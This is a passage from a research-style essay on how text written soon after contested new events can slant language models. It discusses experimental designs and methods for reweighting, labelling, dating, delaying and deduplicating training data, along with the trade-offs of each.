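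Choosing a base model involves a trade-off. The Pythia models' training data ends in 2020, so people have had about five years to write about an event from 2021. But Ceron and colleagues found no significant stance in Pythia on four of their eight policy issues, which makes changes hard to detect. Olmo 3's base model has clearer stances, but its data runs into 2025, so people have had much less time to write about later events.

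The researchers would then measure each copy's stance by wording the questions in many ways, including reversed ones, and record neutral answers separately from opposing answers that cancel out. They should repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. They should also give every copy the same post-training and test it again to see whether users would encounter any difference.

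Polls from the first month and from later would help interpret the results. Suppose that 70% of the answers from the first copy support a new law, and that polls showed 50% support in the first month and 55% two years later. The 20-point gap between the answers and the first poll is a skew toward the people who wrote early, since public opinion moved only five points. On questions of fact, such as what caused a fire, later official findings would be a better standard than polls.

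Old issues serve as controls. For the death penalty, say, the researchers would train one copy on a single month of text and another on text spread over later years. The base model has already read decades of argument about it, so the two copies should differ little. If they differ a lot, something other than the newness of the issue must be responsible, such as the style of writing that people use in the heat of the moment. With *E* for the average stance after training on one month's text and *L* for the average after training on later text, the effect of newness is:

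effect = (*E*new − *L*new) − (*E*old − *L*old)

Suppose the stances, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.30 and 0.10 on new events and 0.55 and 0.50 on old issues. The effect would be the difference on new events minus the difference on old issues, or 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. But early writers may favor one side on one event and the opposite side on the next, and these effects could average to zero even if every event had a large skew. The researchers would therefore have to score each stance toward the side that the early text favored, and identify that side before training.

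The number of events matters as much as the design. If the difference between the two copies typically varies by 0.3 from issue to issue, comparing 20 new events with 20 old issues would give a standard error of about 0.095, too large to distinguish an effect of 0.15 from chance. With 40 of each, the standard error would fall to about 0.067, just small enough to detect that effect.

A cheaper version would use existing models. Osman and colleagues collected politicians' posts dated from January 2023 to April 2026 but did not analyze them by date. Researchers could pick controversies that began in that period and test several generations of open models on them, so that each controversy was new for one model and old for another. Differences between generations on old issues would roughly show how much the models had changed for other reasons, such as post-training.

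## How could data on a contested new topic be selected or reweighted?

A developer can change how much each author's text counts, how much each source counts, and when text about an event enters training. In the formula *e* × (*a* − *b*), weighting authors is meant to bring *a*, the support among early writers, closer to *b*, the support in the comparison group. Weighting sources or waiting for later text can lower *e*, the share of text that early writers supply. No published experiment seems to have tried these methods on an emerging event and then measured a model's stance. The existing evidence comes from tests of factual knowledge, general ability and how well models predict text.

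### What should the text match?

The right weights depend on whether the developer wants the text to match the public's views, the judgment of experts, the balance of evidence, or a fair account of each side. These targets lead to very different collections of text about the suspension of the two Claude models in June 2026. Text that matched the public's views would include writing by many people with little to say about export controls, while text that matched expert judgment would come mostly from lawyers and security specialists. A fair account would include one good statement of the case for the controls and one of the case against, regardless of how many people held each view.

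Selecting data to match the public's views makes sense for opinions. If half of a country supports a law, a collection in which half the authors support it is accurate. On questions of fact, though, the same rule preserves the public's mistakes. If 60% of people believed that the suspension began on 14 June, two days after it actually did, a representative collection would give the wrong date more often than the right one. In Krestnikov's experiments, small models did not favor the truth when the errors followed one false rule. Anthropic's own dated notice should outweigh any number of posts about when the suspension began.

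Even for opinions, reweighting posts is an indirect way to teach a model what the public thinks. A news report about a poll can state in one sentence that 52% of adults support a law, and a model that learns this sentence can give users that figure. The model's own answers may still lean the way most of the posts lean, which is the reason to reweight the posts as well.

The other targets also have problems. Experts can be one-sided too, as the leading journals were about the origin of COVID-19 in early 2020. The balance of evidence is the natural target for facts, but somebody has to judge it, and there may be little evidence in the first weeks. A fair account of each side requires deciding which positions count as sides, and equal space can make a fringe claim look like half the debate.

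A developer could weight factual claims by the evidence for them and represent the different sides fairly in disputes about values. But the same post may contain both a wrong date and a reasonable complaint, so a single weight for the whole post cannot serve both purposes.

### Weighting by author

Survey researchers routinely correct unbalanced samples with weights. For each group of people:

weight = share of the target population / share of the sample

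For example, Mitchell and Hitlin report that in 2012, half of the adults who posted news on Twitter were under 30, compared with 23% of all adults. The weights are 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46 for the younger group and 0.77 / 0.50 = 1.54 for the older group. In training, the developer would sample each post by an older author about 3.3 times as often as each post by a younger one.

Weighting has a statistical cost, because the result depends more heavily on fewer posts. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted posts that would carry the same information:

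effective size = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)² / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

For 1,000 posts, half from each age group, the effective size is 1,000² / (500 × 0.46² + 500 × 1.54²), or about 774. That loss is tolerable. But if a group makes up 20% of the public and only 1% of the authors, its weight is 20, the effective size falls to about 215, and ten posts supply a fifth of the weighted training data on the subject. If one of those ten authors has odd views, they are counted 20 times. The formula also treats the posts as independent, so the true effective size is lower when a few people wrote most of them.

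The correction works only if the people who post resemble the rest of their group. Suppose 80% of the younger posters and 50% of the older ones support a new law. Support among the posts is 65%, and weighting lowers it to about 57%. If 70% of all younger adults and 40% of all older adults support the law, support among all adults is about 47%. Weighting removes less than half of the error, because the posters in both groups are more likely to support the law than other people their age.

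Weighting can also make a sample less representative of public opinion. Among people who posted news on Twitter, 57% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 46% of the public, so weighting by party to match the public would count their posts at 0.81 and everyone else's at 1.26. But tweets about Obama's 2012 State of the Union address were much more critical than the public, and giving Democrats less weight would probably have made the tweets look even more critical.

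Weighting also cannot add the views of people who wrote nothing. Mitchell and Hitlin found that only 3% of adults regularly or sometimes posted news on Twitter, so weighting would have had to use that 3% to represent everyone else. If a group has no authors in the collection, its weight cannot be calculated, because that would require dividing by zero.

The developer also has to know who the authors are, but a crawled comment usually comes with only a username. Software can estimate an author's age or politics from a photograph or writing style, but its errors weaken the correction. If the software assigned 80% of the authors in the Twitter example to the right age group, people under 30 would account for 34% of the weighted text instead of the intended 23%.

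Guessing people's traits also puts their privacy at risk. To weight a few thousand posts about one event, the developer would create a file of presumed ages, races and political views for people who never agreed to it. The file could leak or be used for another purpose, and wrong guesses could harm people as much as right ones. European data protection law treats race and political opinions as special categories of data, which companies may process only under narrow exceptions.

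A less intrusive method is to weight whole platforms or communities, using surveys of who uses them. This requires no guesses about any individual, but it treats everyone on a platform alike.

### Weighting by source

Developers already weight sources through data mixing. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as choosing what share of the training data comes from each group of documents, or domain. The best shares are those that give the trained model the lowest prediction error on held-out text.

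The cheapest methods follow a fixed rule. One common rule flattens the natural proportions *p* with a number *T*, called the temperature:

share of domain *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / (*p*₁^(1/*T*) + *p*₂^(1/*T*) + … + *p*ₙ^(1/*T*))

At a sampling temperature of *T* = 1, the proportions stay as they are, and they approach equality as *T* grows. Developers use this mainly to keep languages with a lot of data from crowding out those with little, and several multilingual models used a temperature of 3.33.

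The rule could work the same way for types of source. Suppose the text about an event is 80% comments, 15% news and 5% long analysis. At a temperature of 3.33, the shares become 49%, 30% and 21%. If 70% of the comments support a new law and everything else is evenly split, the share of text supporting the law falls from 66% to about 60%. The drawback is repetition, since each piece of analysis appears in training about seven times as often as each comment. If there are only three such pieces, their writers gain a lot of influence. Another rule, UniMax, limits this repetition by capping how many times any domain's text can be repeated.

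Other methods learn the shares by training small models. *DataFlex* (2026) sets out the three steps of the best-known one, DoReMi:

1. Train a small reference model on the default proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and keep raising the share of the domains on which its prediction error exceeds the reference model's by the most.
3. Train the large model from scratch on the resulting shares.

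As *CausalMix* (2026) describes it, RegMix uses regression to predict the best data mixture from the results of many small models, much like the Olmo 3 developers' search. Such methods now need less compute. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a method that adds less than 2% to the compute needed for the final training run, and the mixture it found with a model of 82 million parameters also worked for one with 1.2 billion. But Chen and colleagues conclude that good mixtures often fail to carry over to other models, domains or held-out text.

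The methods also produce widely different results, even when they start from the same data. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) compares the shares that three of these methods gave to two parts of the Pile.

| Method | General web pages | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 61% | 7% |
| RegMix | 87% | 2% |
| Bayesian reweighting | 59% | 31% |

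With the third method, a Wikipedia article about a new event would count about fifteen times as much as with the second. The Bayesian method's developers argue that theirs is the only one that reflects Wikipedia's importance, but they judge that importance by general performance. None of the three methods was designed to account for who wrote the text or what they thought. DoReMi would raise the share of social media posts if the proxy model predicted them poorly, whichever side they took.

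These methods are also too coarse to balance the discussion of a single event. If a corpus contains 50,000 documents about an event, each 500 tokens long, that is 25 million tokens, or about 0.0004% of what Olmo 3 saw in pretraining. Changing the balance within that text would barely affect the average prediction error. A developer who wanted balance on one event would have to build a held-out collection for it, such as equal numbers of careful essays from each side, and search for the mixture of sources that best predicts those essays. Someone would still have to choose the essays, which might not exist in the first weeks after the event.

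Dividing the data into finer domains would help. With the topic and page-type labels that Wettig and colleagues developed, developers can set the share of political comments separately from that of cooking comments. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) notes that mixing by these categories produced better models than mixing by source. Researchers compared the models on general ability, so the effect of this mixing on political balance is unknown.

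### Labels and limits on copies

A developer can put a label, such as the site's name, in front of each document instead of changing how much of each source a model sees. The model can then learn which claims go with which kind of source, as a model did in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, where the labels were random strings of letters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them.

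Results for topic labels are mixed. In that study, broad topic and quality labels did not speed up training. But *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that a two- or three-word topic written by a model, such as "gaming forum", worked about as well as the site's name, with average scores of 56.6 and 56.7. *Beyond URLs* (2025) may explain the difference, because it found that detailed labels help and coarse ones do not. It also found that combining two useful labels brought no further gain.

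A label like "social media, first week" is therefore more promising than "politics". But models may come to depend on the labels. In an experiment with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden structure of a text from a short prompt. People's questions about the news are often short and come without labels. Nobody seems to have tested whether labeling early posts keeps their slant out of the answers to such questions.

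A developer can also limit near-identical posts. Olmo 3's data processing removes repeated passages, but most of these posts are too short for it to catch. A stricter rule could group posts that differ by a few words and keep at most five from each group.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the collection is for. Ten thousand copies of a slogan may come from an organized campaign or from ten thousand people who mean it. Deleting the sincere copies is a mistake if the collection is supposed to reflect the public's views, but five copies are enough if it is supposed to give a fair account of each side. The rule would also miss a campaign that uses a language model to reword every post, and Chang and colleagues found that models retain paraphrases about as well as copies in the long run.

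### Dating the documents

Training documents normally don't come with the date they were written. A model may therefore be trained on one text that says a footballer plays for one club and another that says he plays for a different club, and assign less probability to each. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested the simple remedy of putting the year before each text, as in "year: 2014".

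Researchers continued training the language model T5 on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with and without the year, and asked it to fill in facts that change, such as who runs a company. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Training | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Year in front of each text | 29.6 | 22.2 |
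| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |

When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the model trained without dates named Janet Yellen, who had left the previous year, and the model trained with dates named Jerome Powell. The gains are modest, and the smallest model tested showed none on these questions. But adding a date label requires almost no extra resources, while keeping a separate model for each year took nine times as many parameters.

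Including dates with training documents would let a model learn that one account of the Grenfell Tower fire comes from June 2017 and another from the inquiry's 2019 report. That could keep the model from confusing an early death toll with the final one. Dates would not help with an event so new that only early accounts exist.

Dhingra and colleagues grouped their articles by year and left months and days to later research. A label of "2017" would group the first night's posts about the Grenfell fire with the next six months of reporting. A publication date can also mislead, since an article from 2024 may quote at length from material written in 2017.

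Many web pages have no reliable date. The crawl date shows only that the page existed by then. Software can estimate a text's date from its vocabulary, but according to *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, such estimates are typically accurate to a year or a month at best. An error of one month hardly matters for a page from 2010, but on a new topic it could make a first-week rumor look like a considered later account.

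In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, their system leaves out every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. This reduced by up to 15% the errors that came from using information from after the question's date. A system for contested events would instead need to rely less on the earliest text. Its slices would have to be weeks long, so each would contain very little text.

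Telling a trained model the date is much easier but a weak substitute. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark of changed administrative facts in Vietnam, reviews earlier experiments in which adding the date and the training cutoff to a question brought mostly small gains. In one study it cites, changing only the date in the system prompt moved scores by up to 14 points on questions unrelated to time.

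### Holding back new events and adding them later

If early text is one-sided, a developer can wait for other people to write about the topic. In the invented example without a social media license, waiting six months after the event would already cut the share of early text to 69%.

To benefit from waiting, a developer has to filter documents by the events they discuss rather than by the date they were written. Suppose a developer collects text until December 2026. It would leave out text about anything that began after June, but keep what people wrote between July and December about earlier events. If it instead discarded everything written after June, the cutoff would move to June, and all of the text about events that began that month, such as the suspension of the Claude models, would still be early. To filter by event, software would have to recognize which events each document is about,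 and many documents discuss a new event and an old one together.

One objection to waiting is that it leaves models ignorant of recent events, which users are likely to ask about. Making a model larger does not fix this by itself, according to a review of earlier research in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of historical Polish.

Lacking data on an event does not make a model neutral about it. Sanders and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which lacked data on the war in Ukraine, misjudged American opinion on it. Live search can supply the missing facts, but in the first days after an event it finds mostly the same early posts that would have gone into the training data. If people stop writing about the event after a week, no better account will replace those posts.

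Delay is easier to defend if the developer adds the event soon afterward, and the evidence on updating is encouraging. In the experiment with dated news, Dhingra and colleagues updated their model on an equal mix of new and old articles, and it took 10,000 training steps to match a model retrained from scratch for 300,000. The version without dates also learned about the new year but retained less about earlier ones.

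Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested updates on a much larger scale, using 114 releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the first release and then updated it on each later one in turn. When they used only new text, the model forgot much of the older web text. When they drew half of each update from earlier releases and made each successive update change the model less, it predicted web text about as well as a series of models retrained every two years, with 2.6 times less computing.

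The best proportion of old text varied by subject. Repeating old text helped with mathematics, where old explanations stay correct, and hurt with PyTorch, a programming tool that changes quickly. A developing news story is probably more like PyTorch. Li and colleagues suggest filtering the repeated text as a future step. A developer could use such a filter to drop posts from a story's first week once later accounts exist.

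Midtraining is a natural stage for adding those later accounts, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that it changed the year a model treats as the present. A small set of inquiry reports, court rulings and long articles might therefore have more effect there than in the main mix. But *Wieszcz-XIX* cites a study of eight tasks in which continued training recovered only part of the performance lost to outdated data, so late additions may not fully replace what the model learned first.

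Ordering the main training data by date could help too. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained two six-billion-parameter models on 2.5 trillion tokens each, one on shuffled web text and the other on web text in date order. The two had about equal general ability, but the one trained in date order had more up-to-date knowledge. Order may not explain the whole difference, because the shuffled text covered 2020 to 2024 and the ordered text 2018 to 2025. Most of the questions were also about sports and awards, where the latest answer is the right one.

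In Zhao and Zhu's experiments with artificial biographies, models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact later, but they forgot old ones. When only the recent records were in date order and the older ones were shuffled, models retained the old facts and still needed 16% to 44% fewer steps. This arrangement would suit a developer who expects to revise what a model knows about recent events. Its weakness is that the model finishes training on text about the newest events, all of it written soon after they happened.

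None of these experiments measured opinions, but existing models could provide a first test. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses ChronoGPT, a family of small models with one cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. The Grenfell fire happened six months before the 2017 model's cutoff and 18 months before the 2018 model's, and the inquiry published its first report before the 2019 model's cutoff. Asking all three models the same questions about responsibility and public spending would show whether waiting changes the answers, at least in models of this size.

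### Removing outdated versions

A developer can also delete early accounts once better ones replace them, using software that groups versions of the same page and keeps the latest. Ordinary removal of duplicates can instead leave the data weighted toward older versions, which is how the Pythia models that Cheng and colleagues tested ended up with an older effective cutoff.

Which copy survives depends on the order in which the software processes them. Li and colleagues normally removed duplicates only within each monthly release, because comparing a new release with older ones could delete an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed. When they also compared across releases, going back up to ten months, prediction errors on Wikipedia facts fell slightly. But on the documentation for NumPy, another programming tool, the gap between the updated model and a model trained on all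 the releases together more than doubled, from 0.038 to 0.088. They suspect that stricter removal leaves too little text on rare subjects. If so, it could also leave too little on a minor controversy.

For a contested event, the developer would want to match pages by address and keep the newest version, since a much-expanded article no longer resembles its first draft. This works for news sites and encyclopedias, but it leaves quotations of the first version on other sites and cannot update posts that their authors never revised. It also removes the record of early reporting. A user may want to know what newspapers reported in the first week of the Grenfell fire, and a model trained only on the final versions could not answer. Keeping both versions with their dates avoids that loss, if the dates are reliable.

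### Do curators replace one slant with another?

Every method here lets someone decide whose text counts, and people make such choices even when they aren't thinking about politics. To filter their web text, Fabre and colleagues scored each page by its resemblance to several kinds of writing and set the value of each kind by hand. They gave books a value of 1.0, Wikipedia and lifestyle content 0.8, and scientific and humanities writing 0.2. Another team could reasonably have swapped the last two values.

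Crawlers, paywalls, quality filters and publishers' blocks have already changed the mix of data before anyone thinks about balance. A developer who does not reweight the data therefore accepts the weighting this process produces, which is not neutral.

A rule for selecting or reweighting data is easier to defend if it ignores the opinions in the text. For example, a developer can cap comments at 40% of the text about every event, without knowing in advance which side the cap will help. But such a rule may not correct an imbalance of opinion, and may even worsen it if the news coverage is more one-sided than the comments.

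Selecting equal numbers of supporters and opponents avoids this, but it requires software that recognizes opinions, and that software's errors can skew a collection that was already balanced. Suppose a collection has 100 right-leaning and 100 left-leaning news articles. At the accuracy Ceron and colleagues measured for their method, the software would identify 75 of the right-leaning articles and 59 of the left-leaning ones. A developer who added left-leaning articles until the two counts matched would end up with about 127 left-leaning articles and 100 right-leaning ones.

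Publishing the target and the weights would let outsiders object to particular choices. The developer can also test how much the choices matter by training copies of one base model further on two or three defensible weightings and comparing their answers. If the copies take nearly the same stance on the event, arguing over the weights is not worth much delay. If their stances differ a lot, the model's position depends on a decision made by a few people at the company, which is a good reason to train the assistant to lay out the dispute instead of taking a side.
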